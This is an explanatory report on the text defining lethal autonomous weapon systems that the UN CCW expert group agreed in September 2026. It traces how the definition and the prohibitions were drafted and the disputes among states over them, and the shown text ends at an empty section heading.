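# The text on lethal autonomous weapons agreed by the UN expert group in September 2026

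## What was agreed, and by whom

Lethal autonomous weapon systems can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. Governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014. On 5 September 2026, the news agency AFP reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Arab News, 2026). The text was not yet public, and a decision on whether to move towards a treaty would follow in November.

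The UN expert group adopted a report, not a treaty. The group works under an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN hosts the meetings and supplies the secretariat, but only the 128 states that have joined the CCW take the decisions. No state signed anything, and Reuters, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), described the document as non-binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reproduces in full the post in which the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement. His wording was narrower than the headline: "128 states have reached consensus in the GGE LAWS", where "GGE LAWS" is the diplomats' abbreviation for the expert group.

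According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's report contains a characterization of the weapons, an affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, nonetheless considers the text "significantly watered down" by changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on.

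### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that its parties regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The convention is mostly a framework for five protocols that contain the actual limits, each a treaty that binds only the states that have consented to it. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols. Any binding CCW rules on autonomous weapons would probably form a sixth.

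The parties decide by consensus. A decision passes if no party formally objects, so a single government can block a paragraph it dislikes. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), by a former member of the US delegation, the expert group's delegates often settle some of the wording under this rule very late on the final night, while other provisions they have discussed at length are dropped because somebody still objects.

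The rule applies even to procedural matters. On 31 August 2026, the first day of the last session, Russia's delegate agreed to confirm the rules of procedure, but warned that the confirmation would lose its force if any non-governmental organisation accused a state party of anything. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of transcripts that the UN produces by speech recognition and does not treat as official records.

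Agreement means only that no state objected, and 128 is the number of states entitled to object. Just Security puts the usual attendance at 80 to 100 governments, so some of the 128 were probably counted as agreeing because they were absent. The states present also wanted different things. Austria and Türkiye both joined the consensus, but Türkiye had told the group hours earlier that its work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, while Austria afterwards called for the elements to become the basis of treaty negotiations.

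### The expert group and its mandate

Diplomats call the body the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, and its official subject is "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Its members are state delegations made up of diplomats, lawyers and military officers who speak for their governments, so the word "experts" is a little misleading. Every CCW party may attend, and other states can observe. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), academics and campaign groups also take part in the discussions. All the major military powers attend, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

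Discussion under the CCW began with an informal Meeting of Experts in May 2014, where the ICRC presented the results of its own expert meeting on autonomous weapons and noted that they had no internationally agreed definition. In 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced these informal talks with the present group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Over the following decade the group agreed 11 Guiding Principles and six annual reports, none of them legally binding. For most of that time the parties renewed its mandate one year at a time. Delegates had two one-week sessions each year to reach consensus, and they lost whatever they had not agreed by the end of the second, including much of their progress. In late 2023 the parties gave the group several years to work on a single text. By September 2025, 42 states had declared in a joint statement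 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will (2025). The UN General Assembly had also adopted annual resolutions on the subject, but it has not tried to replace the group, and its December 2025 resolution welcomed the group's work.

The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", together with "other possible measures". The elements are paragraphs that could go into a finished document, the instrument, which might be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left that choice open, so governments that want a treaty and governments that oppose one could work on the same draft. Delegates were still reminding each other of this in the final week. On 3 September, Portugal's representative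 pointed out that the group was not negotiating a treaty and said everyone could therefore be more flexible about wording.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group throughout the mandate. A week after the adoption, he presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, the periodic meeting where the CCW's parties take their main decisions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told the committee that the group had met formally for 30 days, ten a year from 2024 to 2026, in two sessions each year with many informal consultations in between.

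He drafted the text but could not impose wording on anyone. During the second session of 2024 he put forward a rolling text, a working draft that he then kept revising. He had assembled it from states' proposals in the first session and the group's earlier conclusions. As he revised it, he also had to judge what to give up. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, he explains why he deleted one paragraph. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He saw no alternative to the two words and left the matter to future negotiations.

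### The law the group started from

According to Just Security, the group's central premise is that existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons, as it does to all other weapons. Much of the drafting therefore concerned how states can ensure these weapons comply with three old rules.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. A gun crew that sees a howitzer and a farmer's tractor in the same field may fire only on the howitzer.

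The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sniper on its roof.

Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or carry out an attack must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. For example, a drone operator who can let a school bus pass before hitting an ammunition truck must do so.

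All three rules require a judgement about a particular place and moment. It is fairly clear who makes that judgement, and when, if a person fires a weapon at a target they have chosen, but much less clear if software chooses the target some time after a person switches on the system. Most of the disputes over the text stem from this difficulty.

### The sequence of drafts

The rolling text went through several versions in its first two years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists one of 26 November 2024 and another of 12 May 2025, with partial revisions during the sessions of March and September 2025. For the last year of the mandate the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA, lists five documents that matter for following a provision to its final wording:

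1. The rolling text of 18 December 2025, which delegations discussed in March 2026. It opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) puts it, so even its settled passages were provisional.
2. The rolling text of 5 June 2026. In den Bosch revised the draft after the March session and removed the boxes that had divided earlier versions into parts. He consulted the parties on it on 19 and 22 June, and observers on 24 June.
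3. The draft final report of 7 July 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1). Here he placed the June text inside the conclusions of a report and added the usual procedural sections.
4. The revised draft of 3 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1), which the secretariat sent out on the Thursday morning of the final week, with a day and a half of meetings left.
5. The final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3).

Between the July and September drafts, the Chair also circulated a long set of suggestions on 11 August and a separate set on the definition on 31 August. He said the first set did not revise the draft. He wanted to see which formulations delegations might accept, and he tested them in informal consultations on 14, 18 and 25 August.

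Accounts differ on the date of the last document. In den Bosch gives Friday 4 September, as does the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. According to the United Nations transcript of the Friday meeting, the Chair suspended proceedings, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to come back at 7.30 in the evening. Under this diplomatic fiction, the conference formally stays on its last scheduled day while delegates negotiate past midnight, which explains the two dates.

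### The layout of the final report

Paragraph numbers differ between versions of the text. The definition is in paragraph 1 of the December rolling text, but in paragraph 25 from July onwards, because the procedural sections of the report come first. In the July draft, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026), the prohibitions ran from paragraph 31 to 34. When the Chair deleted paragraph 34 on 3 September, the paragraph on the human role moved from 36 to 35. Paragraph 46 was part of the set of elements on 3 September, but a day later it contained the recommendations. At least two more paragraphs must have disappeared or merged in between.

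The table combines three accounts of the report. Its four sections follow the Chair's description on 3 September, and its order of subjects follows the one he gave the preparatory committee after the adoption. Sari quotes paragraph 25 from the adopted report. Paragraph numbers 36, 37 and 46 come from Türkiye's statement on the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, so edits that evening could have changed them.

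| Section of the report | Paragraphs | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction, and II. Organization and work of the group | before 25 | Procedure |
| III. Conclusions, subsection A: set of elements and other possible measures | 25 | Characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system |
| | from 26 | Application of IHL, with the related prohibitions and regulations |
| | up to and including 36 | Control and human judgement, how people exercise it, and related measures |
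| | 37 | Legal reviews |
| | 38 to 45 | Measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle; the requirement that its use and anticipated effects can be understood; responsibility and accountability |
| IV. Recommendations | 46 | Two recommendations to the Seventh Review Conference |

Türkiye also pointed to the word "must" in paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42. The word caused difficulty in a non-binding document, and Türkiye stated for the record that it read each "must" as referring to obligations a state already has.

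The group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended on the morning of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the parties decided that morning to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

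## The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system

The prohibitions and safeguards in the set of elements apply only to weapons that fit the description in paragraph 25. Pakistan's delegate told the group on the morning of 31 August 2026 that this paragraph sets the scope and that the legal consequences come in other paragraphs, according to the United Nations transcript. France pointed out that afternoon that a weapon outside the description would be exempt only from the measures specific to autonomous systems, since international humanitarian law still governs its use.

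Diplomats call the paragraph a "characterization" and avoid the word "definition". Czechia's delegate said it was meant to identify the systems under discussion, not to establish a final legal definition. Switzerland said that the exact scope of any future instrument was a matter for negotiations.

### How the wording changed

The group left paragraph 25 until very late. When in den Bosch introduced the revised report on 3 September, he asked delegates not to touch the paragraph because he was "still doing some thinking" on it, according to the United Nations transcript. The next afternoon, a few hours before the group adopted the report, he put a text on the screen and read out a series of understandings about its meaning.

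That statement, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, contains three expressions from the final wording: "is capable of", "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" and "specific group of targets". The table compares them with the December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS. For the other clauses, the right-hand column follows the June to August drafts, and the last edits may have changed those clauses.

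| Part of paragraph 25 | December 2025 draft | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The CCW, and "for the purpose of these elements", all in brackets | The CCW |
| What the system consists of | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | June: weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". 31 August: components "that operate together" |
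| What it does | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | 31 August: the same three tasks, "with lethal force". 4 September: "is capable of" replaces "can" |
| Absence of a human | No intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by a human being "operating the system" |
| A: what does not take a system out | A human operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)" | A person fixes in advance, through design, programming or other means, "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" |
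| A: what does take a system out | Nothing | The personnel behind the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets" |
| B: non-lethal use | Use that only injures people or damages objects does not take a system out | The same |
| C: later changes | States may modify the description or exclude types of system | States may also include further types |

The wording on components concerned weapons whose parts are in different places. For example, a launcher may be in a field, its radar on a truck several kilometres away, and the software that picks the targets in a command post. Russia wanted the definition to cover such systems as well as single self-contained devices. Israel feared that the phrase "functionally integrated" would also cover outside sources that merely supply a weapon with information, and the United States said that the phrase "really doesn't work for us".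 In den Bosch then proposed "that operate together", which he thought meant the same and would be easier to translate. Russia and the United Kingdom accepted it that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Identify, select and engage

A weapon identifies a target when its sensors and software match an object to a target profile, the stored description of what to attack. It selects the target when it chooses that object over others, and it engages when it fires at the object or steers itself into it. France and Italy told the group that a system must perform all three tasks without a human to fall within paragraph 25. If a person does the targeting and the machine only delivers the explosive, the weapon falls outside that paragraph.

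In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) quotes an older formula that omits "identify" and covers weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. According to Norway, the group's own earlier drafts had treated identification as an alternative to the other tasks, and making it a further condition was "a big concession". The December draft already joins "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch presented his changes to the rolling text to observers at an online consultation on 28 January 2026.

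Including "identify" in the definition can change which weapons it covers. Suppose a soldier watching a drone's video feed marks ten vehicles as enemy armour, and the drone then decides by itself which of them to hit, and when. The drone meets a definition that requires a system to select and engage targets, but not one that also requires it to identify them, because the soldier did that.

South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", hoping to build some reliability into the definition. Norway sympathised but warned that the text would then exclude weapons too crude to positively identify anything, which ought to worry people most.

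Cuba asked for human control to appear in the definition as well. In den Bosch resisted all such additions. He told the group that other paragraphs deal with control and with the protection of civilians, and that paragraph 25 would become "a kind of a book" if delegates tried to solve every problem there.

### When a person has chosen the target

Under subparagraph A, a system can still meet the definition even if a person has set its potential targets or their characteristics in advance. If this excluded a system, no weapon would qualify, because a person always determines what a weapon looks for. Pakistan called this provision the heart of the paragraph. China wanted to delete it, arguing that it was vague and might cover ordinary missiles.

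The United States and Israel objected to different parts of the same sentence. The US delegate thought "or characteristics thereof" was unclear and redundant, since choosing a set of potential targets already includes setting criteria for them. Israel wanted to keep the characteristics and drop "set of potential targets", which its delegate thought sounded too much like targets a person had actually picked. The 4 September statement by In den Bosch still contains both expressions.

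Between December and June, the Chair amended the definition to exclude systems when "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood this as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which armies have used for decades and which need no further guidance after a person launches them at a target.

Most of the argument on 31 August concerned the word "group", and Pakistan objected most sharply. Its delegate said that, in practice, military staff determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks of this type" counts as a group, the exclusion negates the sentence before it, and a munition sent to search a wide area for anything that fits a broad profile no longer counts as an autonomous weapon. Pakistan called such a munition the "paradigm case" that the process existed to address.

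The ICRC proposed to solve this by changing "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Brazil, Norway, Austria, Switzerland, Bangladesh and others agreed. Russia said it could not accept that order, and in den Bosch defended his own wording, arguing that the word "group" would add nothing if every member of the group had to be a specific target. Pakistan and Mexico would have been happy to drop "group" and refer only to the "specific target or targets".

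The two wordings can classify the same weapon differently. Suppose a drone pilot sees a column of twelve military trucks and sends a munition against it. Under the Chair's wording, the munition is outside the definition even if it chooses which trucks to strike, because the column is a specific group. Under the ICRC's wording, it would be outside the definition only if the pilot determined which individual trucks to strike. The difference would matter if an ambulance had joined the column.

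The Chair kept his wording but read an explanation into the record on 4 September. He said that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system decides what to identify, select and engage does not count as such a group, so a weapon used against a class remains within the definition. This is very close to the understanding that Pakistan had asked him to record, and it addresses the ICRC's concern about "tanks in general" but not the ambulance case. The explanation was an oral statement and does not appear in paragraph 25. No delegation contested it when he invited comments. Only Türkiye took the floor, and its delegate said she would not talk about paragraph 25 but later added that Türkiye considers the definition merely descriptive.

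Brazil also pointed out that a munition might receive one specific target and then circle for hours or days before finding it. By then civilians may have moved in, and the person who chose the target no longer knows the conditions of the attack. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported the idea because an operator's assessment gets less reliable the longer a system runs and the further it travels.

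That afternoon, In den Bosch tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", which drew practical objections. Singapore's delegate pointed out that nobody who launches a torpedo at a moving ship can specify when it will hit. Taken literally, the phrase would have made the exclusion nearly useless and brought ordinary missiles into the definition. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement". The understandings of 4 September do not address time, so they do not resolve Brazil's case.

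### The word "lethal" and the test of capability

The group's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law (IHL) has no category of lethal weapons. IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Austria would have preferred to omit "lethal". To address the mismatch with IHL, the December draft kept "lethal" in the weapon's name but added subparagraph B, under which using a system only to injure people or destroy objects does not exclude it from the definition.

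Several governments considered this insufficient. Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person" to the opening sentence, because otherwise the definition would include weapons that damage only infrastructure. The United States, India and Israel proposed the milder phrase "with lethal force". Norway's delegate considered the Russian wording unworkable because nobody could tell whether a weapon met the definition until it had been fired. In Norway's view, "lethal" describes at most a weapon's capacity to kill.

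In den Bosch added "with lethal force" to his draft that afternoon. Panama's delegate asked what the phrase meant and whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would still count. In den Bosch admitted that the group needed the words to reach consensus and said that subparagraph B protected Panama's position. He also borrowed a definition from criminal law, under which lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. The loss of a limb counts under that definition. Nigeria, Cuba and Austria still thought that the new words contradicted subparagraph B.

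Australia had already suggested a way to reconcile the opening sentence with subparagraph B. The opening sentence would require a weapon to be capable of lethal force, and subparagraph B would confirm that it need not kill anyone on a particular occasion. This reading only worked if the verb expressed an ability, but the Chair's draft of 31 August no longer included the word "can". Russia, the United Kingdom and Ireland all asked the Chair to restore it.

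The statement of 4 September adopts the reading in full. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, in den Bosch said, "including the manner of engagement". That remark suggests that a reference to lethal force stayed in the opening sentence. He added that the definition does not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose it was designed for, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

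The remark about design was aimed mainly at China, India and Israel. China had proposed to limit the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield, which might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances but is hardly the sort of weapon the group set out to regulate. Israel and India preferred "designed to", and Israel argued that weapons treaties, including the CCW's own protocols, normally define weapons by design. India distinguished its wording from "primarily designed to", the phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which it said had led to disputes.

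In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved excellent against tanks. Norway added that intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are made to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill people. China's worry about marking devices is reasonable, but a definition based on an intention to kill people would have covered only anti-personnel weapons. It would have excluded most of the weapons under discussion, including those that hunt for tanks, radars and ships.

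### Three weapons

The rules are easier to follow when one applies them to actual types of weapon.

If an officer picks out a frigate and launches a missile that uses its own radar to find and hit it, the missile is outside the definition because the officer has determined the specific target.

The answer may change if the officer fires the same missile towards a stretch of sea with instructions to hit any warship it finds, because "any warship" is a class and the missile now selects a target within it. The opening sentence concerns what a system is capable of, while the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack, and in den Bosch said that the two belong together. On the most natural reading, the same missile can therefore be outside the definition in one attack and inside it in another. That works for rules about use but is awkward for rules about development and testing,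 which apply before anyone has planned an attack. Whether those rules cover a system presumably depends on its capability.

A loitering munition that searches for any radar of a given type falls within the definition. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it. In this example, the crew have loaded the signal of a certain air-defence radar without knowing how many such radars there are or where they are. They have set only the characteristics of potential targets, and the munition itself identifies, selects and engages the targets.

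The definition covers the munition even though its purpose is to destroy equipment, because its warhead can kill the radar's operators. If the radar is unmanned, subparagraph B applies. China's wording would have excluded the munition because its designers did not build it primarily to kill people. If the crew instead assign the munition to one particular radar, the exclusion applies, but Brazil's concern arises again if the munition then circles for a day.

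Warships carry rapid-fire close-in defence guns that detect an incoming missile and shoot it down within seconds, too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot. In automatic mode, such a gun performs all three tasks. The crew set criteria such as speed and direction beforehand, but they do not pick out the missile. The gun's function is defensive, but it is capable of lethal force because its shells could kill the pilot of an aircraft that met the criteria. On the Chair's understandings, the definition covers it.

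If an officer has identified a particular salvo and switches on the gun to deal with it, that salvo might count as a specific group of targets. If a sailor operates the gun by hand, France's reading would exclude the gun from the definition because a human does the targeting, but the Chair's emphasis on capability suggests including any gun that also has an automatic mode.

### Too wide or too narrow

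The defence gun is the best evidence that the definition may be too wide. Czechia had warned against automatically including air and missile defences, and the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming rockets, because these protect civilians and soldiers and have to react at once. Norway replied that including them would do little harm, because such systems raise few concerns about the human role. This is persuasive only if the rules in a future instrument are light enough for a defensive gun to satisfy, and Czechia could not yet know what those rules would be. Subparagraph C postpones the question by allowing states to exclude particular types later.

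India had a different concern about the definition's breadth. The definition refers to technological components, and many of these are sensors, chips and software with more civilian than military uses. India asked for a separate paragraph to protect peaceful research. In den Bosch replied that the group's earlier Guiding Principles, which already cover the point, remained valid.

Other critics say the definition is too narrow and has become narrower over time. Human Rights Watch said the report as a whole had been watered down. The clearest complaint about paragraph 25 came from Norway, which called the June wording "a marked step back from the previous version" on the first morning of the final session. A comparison with the December text supports Norway's complaint. Norway had accepted "identify" as a third condition because subparagraph A kept weapons with preset target parameters inside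 the definition, but the June text added an exclusion to that subparagraph. Norway believed that even a weapon with a specific target deserves attention if it operates for a long time or over a wide area.

This narrowing therefore came months before the last night. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still described the July version as "a workable and principled definition" and warned against reducing its scope. The reference to lethal force came after that warning, but it probably excludes little in practice, since almost any weapon that can destroy a vehicle can kill the people inside. The Chair's explanation of "specific group of targets" restored some of the definition's scope by closing the largest loophole that Pakistan and the ICRC had found.

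The United States took a more favourable view. On 31 August its delegate said that the group was very close to agreement and that an agreed definition would be "a tremendous advance". That was a reasonable assessment, since governments had begun these talks in 2014 without one. The US delegation also accepted the addition of "specific" before "group", although it considered the word redundant. When in den Bosch presented the result to the preparatory committee, he said that the definition gave states a common understanding of the subject and was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to the United Nations transcript.

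It is less certain that states share a common understanding. Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk! is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Norway described the relation between the two sentences of subparagraph A as "constructive ambiguity", diplomats' term for wording that each side can read in its own way. Norway could accept this for the time being but would have preferred a broader text, because states can easily narrow a definition once they know what rules go with it, but will find it much harder to widen one.

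## What the text prohibits

Most of what the set of elements prohibits was already unlawful with any weapon. The prohibitions follow five paragraphs on international humanitarian law (IHL) in general. All the prohibitions concern the use of autonomous weapons, while earlier drafts also covered making and transferring them.

### The law that already applies

The five general paragraphs were numbered 26 to 30 by September 2026. Under the first of them in the December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS, the parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons. Under the last, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty regulates. Both paragraphs come almost word for word from the CCW's preamble. Lawyers call the last one the Martens clause, after the Russian delegate who proposed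 it at the Hague peace conference of 1899.

Under the three paragraphs in between, international humanitarian law governs all weapons, old and new, and applies fully to the development and use of autonomous weapons. It binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not machines.

On 3 September delegates let four of the five paragraphs pass without comment, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. They argued only about paragraph 27. The December version had ended by saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch had cut those words because some rules exist only for particular weapons. The US delegate, who had raised this concern in earlier sessions, cited the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons as examples. Russia wanted the words restored, arguing that the law applies whatever the technology and that the technology affects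 only how it applies. The two positions are compatible, and it is hard to see what difference the choice would make to an autonomous weapon. Brazil's delegate suggested that the group spend its remaining time on something more important.

### Three prohibitions on use

Paragraph 31 prohibits "in all circumstances" the use of autonomous weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL".

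A weapon causes unnecessary suffering if it injures soldiers more than is needed to put them out of action. The CCW's ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect is one application of this rule. The general rule is in the CCW's preamble, as Switzerland pointed out, and in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the victims of international armed conflicts. Some military powers have not joined that treaty. Autonomy makes little difference under this rule, because the injury depends on the warhead and not on who or what picked the target.

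An inherently indiscriminate weapon is one that nobody can aim at a specific military target. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with such weapons, and lawyers often cite the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London as an example. The last phrase of paragraph 31 covers any remaining weapons, but it is circular because it forbids using a weapon that nobody can use lawfully. The expert group had already concluded in 2023 that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

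Paragraph 31 therefore adds nothing to the law and very little to the group's own earlier conclusions. It also covers few real weapons. A munition that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier would endanger civilians in a town, but an army could still use it lawfully in a desert with no civilian vehicles.

Paragraph 32 prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". The test applies to a particular attack, so the paragraph might prohibit using that munition in the town but not in the desert.

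Part of this is also existing law. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. That rule does not mention anticipation, but the protocol implicitly requires it elsewhere, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without some idea of what the weapon will do. According to a United Nations transcript from earlier the same week, the ICRC told the group that existing rules oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

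Paragraph 32 is the most useful of the three prohibitions. It turns an assumption behind the older rules into an explicit condition, and a system whose own crew cannot predict its behaviour would fail that condition. The ICRC singled it out in August as a provision the group must keep. The phrase "as required by IHL" leaves open how much the crew must be able to foresee, a question that falls partly under the separate paragraph on predictability and reliability.

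Paragraph 33 prohibits making civilians or civilian objects "the object of an attack". This restates the rule of distinction in nearly the same words as Additional Protocol I and adds nothing to it. The paragraph does not address the most likely accident. If a munition misidentifies a farmer's tractor as a howitzer, no person has made the tractor the object of an attack, and international humanitarian law does not bind the munition. Whether anyone broke the law then depends on the precautions they took and on whether they could anticipate the weapon's effects.

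The United States had no objection to the substance of paragraph 31, but told the group on 3 September that it still had technical concerns about paragraphs 32 and 33 and would want significant edits. Its delegate also thought these two paragraphs overlapped with the ones on either side. In den Bosch set both aside for informal talks. By the next afternoon the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from 38 to 37, as Türkiye's statement in the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows, so the group must have dropped or merged an earlier paragraph. That could have been one of the prohibitions, although in den Bosch still listed "related prohibitions" among the contents when he presented the adopted report.

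### Making, storing and selling

The December draft had a fourth prohibition: states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. A state could have kept or acquired a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them when it no longer needed them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines contains a similar exception.

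This paragraph would have added more than the other three. IHL mostly regulates how armed forces use weapons, and it has no general rule against building or storing one they could never lawfully use. Treaties on particular weapons fill this gap. For example, the mine ban covers production and stockpiling, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits transfers.

On 3 September, in den Bosch deleted this paragraph, then number 34, because he could settle on neither "shall" nor "should". He worried that "should" might weaken existing obligations. That worry is more convincing for transfers than for manufacture, since many states have already accepted limits on arms exports under other treaties. "Must" would probably not have solved the problem either, because states such as Türkiye accepted that word elsewhere on the understanding that it referred to existing obligations, and there is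 no general obligation on manufacture.

At least eight delegations expressed regret or concern about the deletion that day. Cuba's delegate said most of the room had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand's thought the group could still have found wording for the paragraph's main substance. Germany was ready to join the consensus anyway but said for the record that it considers these issues an integral part of future negotiations. Nottingham University, which attended as an observer, proposed a shorter replacement under which states "should refrain" from making or transferring the weapons whose use the group was prohibiting.

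Without this paragraph, the elements do not prevent a company from building and exporting a weapon that nobody is allowed to use. That may matter little if paragraph 31 covers hardly any weapons. But Armenia and India were also worried about diversion, in which a weapon ends up with someone other than its intended buyer. Armenia would have liked the report to address the risks of transfer, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning.

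### Design and development

An engineer may decide years before a war what a weapon's sensors can distinguish, and the soldier who later switches the weapon on can do little to change that. The December draft addressed this in one sentence at the end of its section on prohibitions and human control, which required anyone who designed, developed or used an autonomous weapon to take the preceding rules and measures into account.

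In December this sentence stood between the measures for human control and the paragraph on legal reviews. In the draft of 3 September, the measures were in paragraph 37 and legal reviews followed in paragraph 38, so the sentence was no longer between them. The Chair did not mention it when he listed his main changes that morning, so it had probably been moved or deleted before then.

On 3 September, the text still covered development in its paragraph on legal reviews, which applied to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. Türkiye wanted to delete that phrase because it came from a treaty Türkiye had not joined. However, a review only determines whether the finished weapon would be lawful, while the December sentence required designers to take account of every prohibition and measure on the list.

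Russia, which otherwise opposed new restrictions, proposed an addition to paragraph 32 that would have partly filled the gap. The addition repeated a passage from the group's 2019 report that requires states to consider the risk of civilian casualties when they design, develop, test and deploy weapons. The passage also mentions loss of control over a system and its acquisition by terrorists. Russia saw no reason for anyone to object, since every party had already accepted this wording. The addition would have required states to consider risks, but not to design weapons in any particular way.

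### Which law must a user obey?

The December draft had two standards for using an autonomous weapon. The general rule allowed use only in accordance with IHL, while the paragraph on human control referred to "international law, in particular IHL". By the final week, the Chair's draft used the wider phrase in the general rule as well.

Israel objected that this would import obligations from other bodies of law into a paragraph about armed conflict. Bangladesh had already argued that IHL alone does not settle whether a use is lawful, and had mentioned human rights obligations, state responsibility and international criminal law. Ukraine added the law of the sea, air and space. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, criticised the phrase because, in its view, IHL either applies or does not, and cannot apply "in particular".

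The United States proposed the compromise wording "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". On 3 September, In den Bosch aligned the general rule with the CCW's preamble, which contains these words, and then did the same with the paragraph on human control. According to the United Nations transcript, he described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented the adopted report to the preparatory committee.

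The text's standard is therefore now narrower than international law as a whole, but broader than IHL alone. Australia thought the new phrase covers state responsibility, and Norway thought it covers human rights law to the extent that this law applies in war. States disagree about that extent, and each can interpret the phrase to fit its own view.

The change matters most for the police. A soldier in war may normally shoot an enemy soldier on sight, even one who is asleep. A police officer must follow human rights law, which allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and a last resort. An autonomous weapon that fires at anyone who fits a profile might comply with the rules for soldiers in some battles, but it could hardly ever comply with the rules for police.

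A standard that covers only armed conflict would not restrict a border force that mounts such a weapon on a fence in peacetime. The weapon could still be unlawful there, because human rights law applies, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms for autonomous weapons in general. The wider phrase could not have achieved much under the CCW anyway, because that convention does not cover riots and other violence short of armed conflict. A ban on manufacture would have been more useful, since it can keep a weapon away from the police as well as the army.

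### Should machines be allowed to target people?

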